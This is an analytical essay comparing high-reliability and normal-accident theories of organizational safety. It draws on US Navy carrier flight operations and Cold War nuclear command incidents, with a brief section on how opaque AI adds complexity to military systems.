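# Whether military organizations can be high-reliability organizations

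## Two theories of accidents

Armed forces run some of the most dangerous technology ever built, from nuclear weapons to ships that carry bombs, jet fuel and several thousand sailors. Since the 1980s researchers have disagreed about whether good organization can keep such technology from failing catastrophically. High-reliability theory holds that the right structure, training and culture can prevent serious accidents even in very hazardous work. It came from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, whose members spent time aboard US aircraft carriers. Normal-accident theory holds that some systems will eventually have serious accidents, however well people run them. The sociologist Charles Perrow set it out in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, and the political scientist Scott Sagan later drew on it to explain accidents and near misses in US nuclear forces. A third group, mostly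 safety engineers, thinks both theories pay too little attention to how systems are designed.

### Complexity and coupling

Perrow's starting point was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. *Accidents, Normal*, his later summary of his theory, traces the accident to four separate failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them, but the four interacted in a way that nobody had foreseen. The control room received correct but misleading readings, and the operators followed their training and cut back the high-pressure injection of cooling water, which made things worse. More than half the core melted, and the rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

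The explanation rests on two properties of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that the parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not foresee, which causes problems that are hard to diagnose. Tight coupling means that one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that people have little time or slack to correct an error, so a problem can spread before anyone understands it.

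A system can have either property without the other, so Perrow treats them as the two axes of a grid. A few of his examples show how it works:

| | Linear (parts interact in expected ways) | Complex (parts can interact in unforeseen ways) |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant, chemical plant, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | Vocational school | University |

When part of a dam fails, engineers can understand what has happened, but they cannot isolate the failure from the rest of the structure. A university has the opposite problem. Its parts affect one another in unplanned ways, but a substitute can cover for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. A chemical plant has both problems. It may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault can turn up somewhere that seems unrelated, and the staff cannot pause the process while they work out the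 cause. Perrow puts weapon systems in the same class as chemical plants.

Perrow uses the terms "normal accident" and "system accident" for an accident that arises from unforeseen interactions among a system's parts. Such accidents are rare because several things have to go wrong in the right combination. Perrow calls them normal because the system's design makes them possible, and working harder will not change that. He therefore recommends abandoning, sharply scaling back, or redesigning systems that could kill hundreds of people at once, with any redesign making them simpler and less tightly connected.

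Most accidents are more ordinary: a component fails, and somebody could have prevented it. Perrow puts the Bhopal chemical leak, the Chernobyl reactor explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in this second class because he thinks large, avoidable mistakes caused all of them. This makes his theory hard to test. A few decades without disaster do not refute a prediction of rare events, and a disaster confirms it only if investigators can show that nobody did anything seriously wrong.

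Redundancy, meaning backups or cross-checks, is the obvious way to keep one failure from bringing down the whole system, but Perrow argues that every backup is also one more part that can interact with the others. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives an example from the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Backups are also vulnerable to common-cause failure, in which a single cause defeats several supposedly independent safeguards at once. Adding more copies does not protect against this if they all have the same flaw.

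### Who should decide

Perrow's theory implies that a system that is both tightly coupled and complex needs centralized and decentralized command at once, which he thinks is difficult and perhaps impossible. Tight coupling calls for central control because events move fast and in a fixed order, and only the people at the top can see the state of the whole system. In a complex system, trouble begins with small failures that combine in unexpected ways. Only the people working next to these failures have much chance of understanding what is happening, so they need to be able to make decisions on the spot.

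He found that risky systems were usually too centralized, which he attributed to designers and managers liking to keep power at the center. He did not think decentralizing would solve the problem, since an immediate central response to a failure has advantages. He saw no clear solution short of massive redesign, which would make the systems less efficient.

### What counts as high reliability

The Berkeley researchers Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts accepted in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) that the idea of normal accidents seemed well grounded in experience and theory, but they said a few organizations appeared to be exceptions. The three they were studying ran an electricity grid, air traffic control and flight operations on Navy carriers, and all three did dangerous, complicated work every day with very few failures. The premise of high-reliability theory is that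 organizations can "compensate for well-known human frailties", in Sagan's words, quoted in the essay *High reliability organizations*.

A high-reliability organization is one that runs hazardous, complex technology at high tempo for long periods with very few serious failures. It is hard to say how few. Roberts (1990), in *Some Characteristics of One Type of High Reliability Organization*, proposed asking how many times an organization could have failed catastrophically but did not. If the answer is on the order of tens of thousands, the organization qualifies. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any organization passes this test. In hazardous work one can imagine a catastrophe at any second of the day, so even an organization with daily deaths could pass. They would compare accident rates for a given activity over a common period of operation, and they add that carrier landings do not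 do especially well by that measure. The objection seems right, because a count of disasters avoided means little without the number of chances for disaster and the number of disasters that did happen.

Gene Rochlin, one of the Berkeley group, took a different approach in 1993 and proposed six criteria for high-reliability organizations, which Roberts reproduces in a later review of the field, *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. The organization must stay reliable or lose permission to operate, and it must also deliver a high level of service. It cannot easily trade a little safety for a little more output. It is reluctant to learn by trial and error, because it may not get another chance after the first error. It has to manage complex technology in real time, through events that cannot be fully specified in advance. Outsiders will notice almost at once if either safety or service slips.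 These criteria mostly describe the demands on an organization, and its record much less. An air force could meet nearly all of them and still lose aircraft at an alarming rate, which is presumably why Rochlin's list also covers "reliability seeking" organizations.

What do the successful ones do differently? In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld distilled the research into five habits. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, describes them roughly as follows:

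- Preoccupation with failure: people study every known failure and near miss, and they take a long quiet spell as a sign that they have stopped looking hard enough.
- Reluctance to simplify: they keep different kinds of expertise on hand and argue about what an odd event means before they settle on an explanation.
- Sensitivity to operations: a small group always has a detailed picture of what is happening and keeps checking whether the system's known inputs account for its behavior.
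- Commitment to resilience: teams practice handling surprises, including forming new groups at short notice to improvise a solution.
- Deference to expertise: decisions go to whoever knows most about the problem, and anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations.

The original paper called the last habit "underspecification of structures". The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability* explains this as rank giving way to knowledge, so that a decision can move to the right person anywhere in the hierarchy. This is the closest the theory comes to answering Perrow's dilemma, because an organization that can switch between central and local control need not choose one permanently. Roberts reports that decisions followed the hierarchy during routine work and moved to the experts when the tempo rose or an emergency began.

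Dulac and colleagues doubt that this would carry over to a complex, tightly coupled system, where sensible local decisions may combine badly. They also think the Berkeley group never studied such a system. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened its coupling by dividing the sky into sectors, limiting handoffs between them, and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to fix a mistake. Perrow likewise says that separation rules and narrow routes decoupled the system somewhat. If this looser coupling fully explains the system's safety, the two theories hardly conflict, and the successes of air traffic control support Perrow's. Rochlin and colleagues, however, presented their cases as organizations that succeed under tight coupling and severe time pressure, conditions in which others had predicted failure.

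Both theories also have a sampling problem. Roberts acknowledges that most research in her field starts by picking organizations that the researchers already think are reliable, or ought to be. A habit these organizations share may be just as common among organizations that fail. Perrow criticizes accident investigators for blaming the conditions they find after an accident without ever visiting the plants where the same conditions did no harm. His criticism is sound, but it also applies with some force to his own theory, which began with an accident.

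### Units before services

The original research does not support inferring from a well-run flight deck that the US Navy is a high-reliability organization. Roberts states that the group studied subunits of larger organizations, which may not represent the whole. Flight operations are only part of what happens on a carrier, whose crew must also navigate, handle weapons, manage supplies, and house and feed about six thousand people. The carrier belongs to a task force, the task force to the Navy, and the Navy to the Department of Defense. The project never tried to measure how much a reliable subunit adds to the reliability of the organizations above it.

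A ship's crew can be much more reliable at one task than at another. Rochlin and colleagues were aboard the carrier Enterprise for its 250,000th arrested landing, in which a cable on the deck catches the aircraft. They found no recorded case of the crew losing an aircraft by setting the arresting gear wrongly. But the ship had recently run aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego, possibly in part because it was taking part in an unusually demanding exercise. It is therefore better to assess the reliability of the ship's arresting-gear crews and navigators separately before asking whether the Enterprise as a whole is a high-reliability organization.

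### Three meanings of "reliable"

The word "reliable" can cause confusion because engineers use it for a component that does what its specification requires, which is different from being safe. Dulac and colleagues point out that the operators at Three Mile Island were reliable in this sense, since they followed their training, and the result was a partial meltdown.

For an armed force, "reliable" can mean at least three things: that the force does not hurt its own people, that its weapons work when somebody with authority orders their use, or that it never acts without an order. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, describe the tension between the last two as the "always-never dilemma" of nuclear weapons. Political leaders want the weapons always available, even after a surprise attack, and never used by accident or without permission.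 For example, a coded lock that stops a rogue commander will also stop a loyal one who has lost contact with the president.

The first two can conflict just as sharply, as they did on the carrier Forrestal off Vietnam in July 1967. Cox (2017), in *H-008-6*, a Navy history of the disaster, recounts that the ship had taken on bombs that were more than ten years old and in very poor condition. Newer ones were scarce because the Navy was dropping them on North Vietnam faster than factories could make them. The ordnance officer thought the old bombs should be thrown overboard. Captain John Beling also considered them an extreme hazard, but getting rid of them meant canceling that day's strike, so he reluctantly accepted the risk. Then an electrical fault fired a rocket across the deck and started a fuel fire, and at least one of the old bombs fell into it. The firefighters had trained with the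 newer type and expected to have about ten minutes before a bomb exploded. The first exploded after a minute and 34 seconds and killed almost the entire team. At least nine bombs exploded on the flight deck, eight of them the old type. The disaster killed 134 men.

Beling kept his ship ready to strike when ordered, but doing so put his crew in much greater danger. Anyone who calls a force reliable should therefore say in what sense. A flight deck's accident record is evidence of how safely it operates, but very weak evidence of whether a nuclear force would ever launch without an order.

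### Why opaque AI reopens the question

An AI system is opaque when its users cannot trace its outputs to reasons they can check, and its makers can do so only partly. In a 1991 passage that Dulac and colleagues quote, Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that people in the Berkeley group's successful organizations work with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". Crews who cannot tell why a system recommended a target lack that knowledge, and if the system also acts quickly, they have less time to make up for this. In Perrow's terms, opacity adds to complexity and speed adds to coupling.

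Dietterich, a computer scientist, concluded in 2018 that people and AI must together form a high-reliability organization wherever errors could be catastrophic, and that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot reach that standard. One of his conditions was that the people on the team must be able to understand how the AI is structured and predict what it will do. People cannot, by definition, understand how an opaque AI is structured, so it remains unclear how much an organization can achieve if its members can only predict what the AI will do.

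## The case for reliability: carrier flight decks

Carrier flight decks are the best-known military example of a high-reliability organization, though at first sight an unlikely one. A senior officer asked Rochlin and colleagues to imagine San Francisco Airport with a single short runway that rocks from side to side, where planes take off and land at the same time, at twice the usual rate. Crews refuel them with the engines running, among live bombs and rockets, on a surface wet with salt water and oil. The workers are 20-year-olds, half of whom have never seen an airplane up close.

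The flight deck was the most puzzling of the group's three cases. Air traffic control and electricity companies rely on long training, careful selection and teams that stay together. The carrier performed very well even though its crew was young and largely inexperienced and half of its officers left each year. The researchers concluded that several apparent weaknesses, including the constant turnover and the habit of watching other people's work, help make a carrier reliable.

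### Three researchers on two ships

The fieldwork centered on two nuclear-powered carriers, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise, under a total of four captains. The team followed them through training off California and across the Pacific into the South China Sea, and Roberts watched the first sea trials of a third carrier, the Theodore Roosevelt. *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011), a sympathetic history of the project, quotes Roberts's description of the routine. Over three years, three senior researchers went to sea for five to ten days at a time. One might work the deck while another watched the bridge and the third learned in the tower how to launch and recover aircraft. They typed up their notes every few hours when the pace allowed. Roberts later explained that formal interviews and questionnaires had been of little value because a researcher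 has to know the basics of a place before writing useful questions about it.

The group got this access partly through La Porte, a political scientist and former Marine Corps pilot who, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, arranged the placements. The project began with a one-day workshop aboard the Carl Vinson, which people from the other two organizations also attended. The 1987 article appeared in the *Naval War College Review*, a Navy journal, and its stated purposes included reporting back to "our gracious host, the Navy community".

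### Turnover and training

Almost the entire crew of a carrier changes about every forty months. Officers rotate faster, and because the Navy trains them as generalists, many arrive new to their jobs as well as to the ship. Replacements arrive even during a deployment. One junior officer said that you move on as soon as you have learned 90 percent of your job.

New arrivals cannot learn the work from books. The manuals cover individual tasks in detail but contain little about how to fit them together. Rochlin and colleagues describe the written rules as a record of past errors. The rules help people avoid mistakes much more than they help them do the job well. The researchers doubted that anyone in the Navy knew every task and how it depended on the others, and nobody had written it all down. This is one reason ZOG, a computer system that needed almost exactly that information, ran into trouble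 on the Carl Vinson.

The knowledge survives mainly through the chief petty officers, senior enlisted sailors who have often spent many years in one specialty and who move among similar ships. Many officers have also served on other carriers. Since people come and go a few at a time, some of those aboard always know the ship. A typical lieutenant commander is trying to master his own job while training his juniors and learning about the job he will probably hold next. The authors thought the whole ship resembled "one gigantic school".

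They saw several benefits in this turnover. Procedures have to be robust because newcomers will carry them out. People who move between ships take new methods and cautionary stories with them. Young officers question old habits and the chiefs defend them, which keeps everyone looking at details that a settled crew might stop noticing. They regarded complacency as a major threat to reliability, and turnover gives a carrier crew little chance to become complacent.

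The paper acknowledges that turnover also has costs. Improvements get lost before anyone can consolidate them, and an officer with a gift for some task may never perform it at sea again. It is hard to argue that turnover itself produces reliability, since the paper's other two cases, air traffic control and the power company, did well with stable teams. It seems more likely that the Navy rotates its people for other reasons, such as the hardship of long sea duty, and that the training this requires does more good than the turnover does harm.

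Most of the training takes place during the workup, the months of practice in which a ship and its air wing prepare to deploy. Crews spend weeks landing and moving single aircraft before they gradually increase the number on deck. When a new carrier came out of the shipyard, one member of the research team saw that its crew, which lacked this experience, could not position aircraft on the deck efficiently. The ship's designers had made the problem worse by placing the scale model that the crew used for planning at right angles to the real deck, where it also blocked the handling officer's view from his only window. The crew had the same ranks and shore schools as the crews of other carriers, but it had not yet worked together on that ship.

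Another carrier's workup was cut by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a difficult mid-ocean exercise, which put everyone under enormous strain. They succeeded, although the referees adapted the evaluation to allow for the circumstances. The researchers reported that the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher and that the crew's unhappiness with its own performance hurt morale from then on.

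This is some of the best evidence in the study, because it shows performance changing within one organization when its training changed. But it comes from only one ship, and the shorter workup coincided with a demanding exercise, so it is impossible to say how much each added to the risk. The researchers also judged the risk by eye rather than counting incidents. Still, if two weeks can make a visible difference, a carrier's reliability depends on continual spending and practice, and a good record on one deployment does not guarantee a good one on the next.

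### Rank and negotiation

The researchers expected a ship run by the book, with formal orders and salutes. Much of the ship was run that way, but flight operations were collegial. Officers planned the next day's flying mostly by arguing, in person and by telephone, about how to divide time, aircraft, weapons and deck space. Each officer pressed the other units for support while resisting demands that would endanger his own unit or wear it out. They rarely failed to agree, and only then did they appeal to a superior.

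Rank still mattered, and the researchers thought it made the informal bargaining possible. Everyone knew where everyone else stood, so people had less need to compete for position. Officers of the same rank did compete for good evaluations, but all of them stood to lose if their unit did badly. The researchers rarely saw anyone hoard information or undermine a colleague, which they said was common in civilian organizations.

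There may be no time on deck to ask a superior, so even the lowest-ranked sailor has the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations on seeing something dangerous. A captain of the Carl Vinson, quoted by Flight Safety Australia, said, "Every person can save the boat." Superiors may later review the decision and even criticize it, but they do not penalize the sailor for being wrong, and they often congratulate him publicly for being right.

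Letting sailors stop a launch makes sense because a false alarm usually causes a delay of a few minutes, while a missed warning can lead to deaths. The rule also requires sailors to recognize danger, which they can do if they know what a normal launch looks like. The same authority would be less useful in a job where stopping was itself dangerous, or where nobody present could tell a normal event from an abnormal one. Roberts thought a similar rule would help on the navigation bridge, where the crew worked more formally, so the practices that impressed the researchers were not universal even on one ship.

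### Listening and backup

Nearly everyone involved in landing an aircraft takes part in a continuous conversation over several voice channels. It sounds like meaningless chatter to an outsider. Experienced sailors do not follow every word, but they react almost instantly when something departs from the expected routine. Roberts reports that the carriers of the time had twenty kinds of communication device, from radios to telephones powered by the speaker's voice. Crews also used a buddy system, in which a second crew member watched the first one's work.

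A ship has little room for spare people, so most of its human backup comes from people who already have other jobs. Rochlin and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In "stressing the survivor", each unit normally works below its full capacity so that it can take over from another unit that fails. The researchers saw this during a drill in which the bridge suffered simulated casualties. In the second, mobilizing reserves, people whose main work lies elsewhere know enough to form a replacement team. Generalist officers are well suited to this because many have done or studied several jobs. The Navy used both methods but relied more on reserves.

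Fairly junior officers make crucial decisions in the Combat Direction Center, the single, vulnerable place from which the crew fights the ship. Senior officers monitor them, and other people "just watch" from elsewhere. No other room could take over all the center's work, but somebody could take over each task. If the center can no longer direct the fighters, for example, a radar aircraft or another ship in the battle group can.

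This kind of redundancy gives some protection against common-cause failure, because a radar aircraft several miles away has different equipment, a different crew and a different view. But the protection is limited if everyone receives the same false information.

Other forms of backup make the deck more dangerous. The crew needs spare aircraft and parts to keep fighting after breakdowns and losses, but every additional aircraft takes up space and makes the others harder to move. According to the paper, carrying fewer aircraft would make the deck considerably less dangerous. The Navy accepts the crowding because it wants the ship to deliver as much combat power as possible, and treats the ability to manage the crowding as a measure of competence.

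The crews were also slow to adopt new technology. They welcomed it when it would clearly improve both reliability and effectiveness but resisted it when it was proposed for its own sake, so they still logged data from sophisticated radars in grease pencil. A new method generally had to work on one unit before others would adopt it. The paper admits that it is hard to separate useful caution of this kind from mere tradition.

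### One wrong setting in a million

The study's most precise evidence concerns the arresting gear. When a landing aircraft's hook catches a cable, an arresting-gear engine below the deck absorbs the force. The crew must set the engine for each aircraft's weight and speed. If the setting is too heavy, the engine can pull the hook out of the aircraft, and if it is too light, the aircraft can roll off the end of the deck into the sea.

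The carriers had four engines in separate compartments, each set by hand by its own team. The crew called out the settings, two other stations repeated them, and as many as a dozen people around the ship might be listening. A mistake by one team would affect only one engine. All four would normally be wrong only if the error came from the tower, for instance if the people there misidentified the aircraft, and the tower had further checks to prevent that.

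The Enterprise's 250,000 landings required four settings each, about a million in all, and the crew had no record of losing an aircraft through a wrong one. No one on the newer Carl Vinson could recall a reportable incident of any kind in its first 70,000 landings. Experienced chiefs and the officers who run flight-deck equipment estimated that perhaps six or seven serious setting errors had occurred across the fleet in twenty years. From this estimate, the researchers calculated a rate of about one in a million.

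They do not show the number of settings behind the calculation, but 6.5 errors at a rate of one in a million implies about 6.5 million settings. At four per landing, that is about 1.6 million landings in twenty years, or 81,000 a year. By their figures, a typical deployment involved 8,000 to 10,000 landings, so the fleet would have needed the equivalent of eight to ten deployments a year. A carrier went through the cycle of training and deployment about every eighteen months, so this would have taken twelve to fifteen carriers, roughly the number the US Navy had. Including landings during workups would raise the total and slightly lower the error rate.

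The number of settings is therefore plausible. The number of errors is less certain because it comes from the chiefs' memory. But if they had forgotten half of the serious errors, the true rate would be two in a million, and the arresting gear would still look safe.

The choice of unit makes a larger difference. An aircraft catches only one cable, so the risk per landing is more informative than the risk per setting, and it is four times as high, at about one serious error in 250,000 landings. The paper compares its figure to the chance of a midair collision on a domestic airline flight, but that compares a single setting with a whole flight. Comparing a landing with a flight is more natural and makes the carriers' record look less impressive.

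At this rate, an average carrier could be expected to have about one serious setting error in 250,000 landings, with a better than one-in-three chance of having none. The Enterprise's clean record fits the low rate for the fleet, but it does not show that its crew was better than others. That record also covers only one of the many things that can go wrong in a landing.

A more serious gap is that the Navy classed errors corrected in time as "nonreportable" and did not record them. Suppose one crew sets the gear wrongly once in a thousand times, and its listeners catch all but one in a thousand of those mistakes. A second crew sets it wrongly only once in a million times but never catches the mistake. Both crews will have the same accident record, one uncorrected error in a million settings, even though only the first crew's record depends on its listeners. The researchers were probably right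 to credit the carriers' record to redundancy and to people's familiarity with each other's jobs, given what they heard on the voice channels, but they would have needed a count of corrected errors to show how much the cross-checking contributed.

The lack of a count of corrected errors also fits poorly with a theory that emphasizes studying near misses. Sailors may well have learned from corrected errors by talking about them, but without records nobody could see whether such errors were becoming more common until one went uncorrected.

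### Heedful interrelating

Rules, training and backup do not fully explain how hundreds of people coordinate work that none of them understands as a whole. To explain this, Weick and Roberts (1993) argued in *Collective Mind in Organizations* that a group can have a kind of mind, which consists of the way its members fit their actions together. They called this "heedful interrelating". In their account, people do it continually while they work, and it stops when they stop paying attention to one another.

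The idea has three parts. People contribute by doing their own jobs. They represent the system by keeping in mind a picture of how their jobs connect with everyone else's. And they subordinate their work to that picture by doing their jobs in the way that best serves the joint task.

For example, a handler parking aircraft on the deck could contribute quickly by putting each plane in the nearest free space. A heedful handler would think about which planes have to launch next, which need fuel and where the elevators are, and might choose a less convenient space to leave a path open. Badly parked aircraft can lock the deck, so that nobody can move anything. One of the Berkeley researchers tried arranging the planes on the ship's scale model and locked it so thoroughly that a real crew would have had to push an aircraft over the side.

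*Collective Mind in Organizations* takes the term "heed" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom people act with heed when they act carefully, critically, attentively and with purpose. Heed is broader than concentration, because someone could concentrate hard on a task and still be heedless of its effect on the next person. Weick later recalled that the people who avoided accidents in carrier flight operations always made sure they had an escape route before getting into anything.

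The theory also helps explain how crews can stay reliable despite turnover. Weick and Roberts distinguish how long a group has worked together from how well its members interrelate. A crew of relative strangers can therefore be heedful if the newcomers quickly learn how their work affects others, while a crew that has worked together for years can become careless. The theory also reconciles two statements by members of the Berkeley group, that people in these organizations have nearly full technical knowledge of their operations and that nobody on a carrier knows all the tasks. Both can be true if each person understands his own work thoroughly and knows enough about the neighboring jobs to notice when something does not fit.

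Weick and Roberts claimed that errors decrease as heedful interrelating increases. McKinley, Wood and Moon (2011), in *Low Heed in Organization Theory*, put the same claim in terms of reliability, saying that an organization becomes more reliable as people bring more heed to all three activities. This is plausible, but Weick and Roberts used flight decks mainly to illustrate the idea, and an illustration cannot show that the relationship holds. To test it, researchers would have to measure heed before knowing whether accidents followed. Otherwise it is too easy to conclude that a crew without accidents must have been heedful.

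### Choosing successful cases

Critics most often object that the researchers chose organizations that were already successful. Bourrier confirms that this was deliberate. The group decided at the start which organizations qualified and never intended to take a large sample and see which turned out to be reliable.

The Berkeley team's defense is that it was trying to answer a different question. Most existing research started from disasters, and the team wanted to know how some hazardous organizations avoided failure. In a 1994 reply to Sagan, La Porte denied that this work competed with Perrow's and described it as more of a follow-up. That is a reasonable defense of the project's first aim. A few successful cases are enough to show that an organization can do hazardous work for a long time with very few serious failures, but not which of its habits are responsible. Anyone hoping to copy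 the flight deck would need to know which habits those are.

Roberts herself also says that the team knew little about how the organizations had developed, so it probably failed to notice practices that no longer served any purpose. She illustrates this with a story she calls apocryphal, about a US Army gun crew on the eve of the Second World War. Whenever the gun fired, one soldier stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched, and nobody knew why. A veteran of the previous war explained that the soldier was standing that way to hold the horses, which the crew no longer had.

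Better equipment may also account for much of the Navy's improvement in safety. The Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to figures cited by Flight Safety Australia. These totals cover all naval aviation and are not adjusted for the size of the force or the amount of flying. Even so, a decline this large needs explaining, and the Navy already had chief petty officers and a strict hierarchy in 1954. In the decades after the Second World War, it also introduced angled flight decks, a system of lights and lenses to guide pilots down, and radar control of their approach. Rochlin and colleagues discuss these inventions mainly as things that crews had to learn to use.

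The researchers made a forecast about a navy they had not chosen for its success. The Soviet Union was planning a large nuclear-powered carrier, and its navy had no tradition of operating one. They predicted that its crew would need several workups, each lasting perhaps two or three years, to approach the pace of Western carriers, and that some of the crew would die in the process unless they were very lucky. The Soviet Union never finished the ship, so the forecast could not be used to test their views.

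### Closeness to the Navy

Perrow accused the researchers of getting too close to the people they were studying and losing their objectivity. His concern has some basis, since one of the three had been a military pilot, the Navy controlled access to its ships, and the group left only a sparse account of its methods. The 1987 article also concluded that a safe carrier force has a certain minimum cost and that the Navy must keep its experienced sailors and give its ships enough time at sea, which would have pleased the Navy.

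The researchers described themselves as "informed, yet detached observers". Rochlin later wrote in *How to Hunt a Very Reliable Organization* (2011) that the fieldwork was as intimate as that of researchers who join in the work they study, but that the sites were so dangerous and complex that the team could only observe. Observing without taking part does not guarantee independence. The article gives better evidence of independence because it includes findings that the Navy would not have welcomed. It reports that a cost-saving decision put a crew at greater risk, and it warns that the Navy's "can-do" culture makes officers reluctant to admit until very late that they are not ready. Closeness may have made the researchers generous, but it also let them see problems that they could not have found in official documents.

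The researchers were also modest about their results. The 1987 article calls its conclusions preliminary and the research "far from complete", and it warns that their limited exposure to a few aspects of carrier operations had not given them a comprehensive view. Bourrier adds that the group did not set out to give advice. Rochlin later regretted the name "high-reliability organization" because it suggested that the group had measured these organizations against an absolute and permanent standard. He thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better. Many managers who have since adopted the label treat the findings as a recipe, which the original research does not justify.

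### How hard a test was it?

Roberts concedes that by studying parts of larger organizations, the team may have found a precise answer to the wrong question. Dulac and colleagues make a sharper criticism, which would apply even if the flight deck were not part of a larger organization. They argue that the flight deck is neither interactively complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. In peacetime, when the studies took place, officers could delay flights or divert aircraft if something went wrong. Landing on a carrier is extremely difficult for the pilot, but the technology is well understood. If they are right, the flight deck's success does not contradict Perrow.

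Whether flight operations are tightly coupled depends partly on the timescale. Officers planning the next day's flying have hours to change their minds, but a sailor who sees an obstruction as a plane approaches has seconds and can't consult anyone. Operations are tightly coupled at those moments, and the crews' ability to handle them is an achievement. Dulac and colleagues are more convincing about complexity. Parts of a carrier affect one another in complicated ways, but crews have seen most of these effects before, and their voice checks depend on knowing what a normal landing sounds like. The Berkeley studies are therefore good evidence that trained people can manage fast, dangerous events they understand, but much weaker evidence that they would succeed when a system fails in a way nobody has seen before.

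## The case for limits: nuclear command and control

The people who watch for missile attacks and stand ready to launch nuclear weapons have never faced a real attack, so they depend on drills and simulations, whereas a flight-deck crew handles real aircraft every day. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used formerly secret American records to examine how safely these nuclear crews had worked during the Cold War. He found that backup systems, discipline and trial-and-error learning had not produced a safe arsenal. He argued that a serious accident would eventually happen unless the United States radically changed how it kept its weapons on alert.

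### A hard test

Sagan wanted a case in which normal-accident theory ought to do badly. UNESP's *Origens dos acidentes*, a set of Brazilian university slides on his first chapter, lists his reasons for choosing nuclear weapons. Nobody had ever accidentally set off a nuclear weapon or started a nuclear war. American leaders gave very high priority to preventing nuclear war. The nuclear forces lived somewhat apart from civilian society, under strict discipline and with intense training in shared values. They also had plenty of money, which high-reliability theorists count as an advantage because safety is expensive. Finally, secrecy hides evidence of failure, so a researcher might well find none.

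Sagan then looked for points where the two theories led to different expectations. A high-reliability theorist would expect backups to catch mistakes and the organization to learn from them. A follower of Perrow would expect the backups to interact in unplanned ways and many of the lessons to be lost. Robertson writes in a review of *The Limits of Safety* that Sagan compared the theories using the Cuban missile crisis, the North American warning system and a bomber crash at Thule, Greenland. He used later events, such as the 1973 nuclear alert, to see what the forces had learned.

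Nuclear command and control was in some respects an easier test for Perrow's theory than it might seem, because missile warning is very tightly coupled. In the 1970s satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' notice of missiles from the Soviet Union, but missiles from a submarine near the coast might have left only a few minutes. The forces also lacked the constant real practice that teaches flight-deck crews what a normal landing sounds like. Nobody knows how the first minutes of a nuclear war would look on a screen. A bad result would therefore be strong evidence against the idea that money, discipline and backups are enough, but much weaker evidence against what the Berkeley group found at sea.

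### October 1962

Around midnight on October 25, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence and raised the sabotage alarm. The figure was a bear, but the alarm put other bases on watch for Soviet intruders. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it set off the klaxon that meant a Soviet attack had begun. Pilots ran to their nuclear-armed interceptors. Each plane carried only one man, and Sagan told Racket's *The Duluth, Minnesota, Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War* that only the pilot's determination and training kept him from using the weapon. An officer who had learned of the mistake drove onto the runway, flashing his headlights, and stopped the planes before they took off.

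Three days later, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defense command, that a missile from Cuba would hit near Tampa at 9:02 a.m. The operators had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. Other radars that could have checked the report were out of operation, and the office that normally warned radar crews about passing satellites was busy with other work because of the crisis. NORAD could rule out an attack only after 9:02 passed without an explosion. The incident appears in a list of mishaps from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which follows Sagan wherever accounts differ.

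The Moorestown alarm resembles Three Mile Island because it arose from a combination nobody had planned for: a test tape, a satellite, a missing notice and an idle radar, each harmless separately. The Volk Field alarm had a more ordinary cause, bad wiring that a simple test would have found. But the crisis made that fault much more dangerous, because commanders had suspended practice alerts, so pilots who heard the klaxon had good reason to think it was real.

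The Air Force also went ahead with a routine test flight of an Atlas missile over the Pacific during the crisis. Fortunately, the Soviet Union had no early-warning satellite in orbit that could have detected it (Arms Control Wonk, 2010).

### The bomber over Thule

Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, kept armed bombers in the air around the clock during much of the 1960s. *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's Worst Nuclear Accidents* (2026) describes one whose job was to circle above Thule, where a radar station watched for Soviet missiles crossing the Arctic. If commanders lost contact with the station, the bomber's crew could look down and tell them whether its equipment had failed or the Soviet Union had destroyed it.

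On January 21, 1968, this plane was carrying four hydrogen bombs. About six hours into the flight, the crew complained of the cold. Major Alfred D'Amario, one of the pilots, drew extra hot air from the engines to warm the cabin. A fault in the heater kept the air from cooling properly, and it set fire to foam cushions he had stowed by a heating vent. The crew could not put out the fire and bailed out, and six of the seven survived. The empty plane made a U-turn and crashed on the sea ice about seven and a half miles from the base, according to a March 1968 file published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The conventional explosives in the bombs blew up and spread radioactive material over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion.

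Sagan considered what would have happened if the plane had hit the radar station. Commanders had three main ways to learn of an attack on Thule: the radar's signals, the bomber's radio, and a "bomb alarm", a set of sensors that would detect a nuclear flash. A crash on the station would have cut off the radar and the bomber's radio at the same time, while the bomb alarm would have shown no nuclear explosion. This would have been consistent with a conventional attack meant to disable US warning systems before a missile strike.

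Even the bomb alarm was not fully independent. According to a former worker's story retold by Wentworth, its cable ran through a building on the base that the plane narrowly missed. The plane crashed seven miles away, so "narrowly" seems too strong, though a bomber covers that distance in a minute or two. If the plane had destroyed both the station and the cable, one cabin fire would have cut off all three sources.

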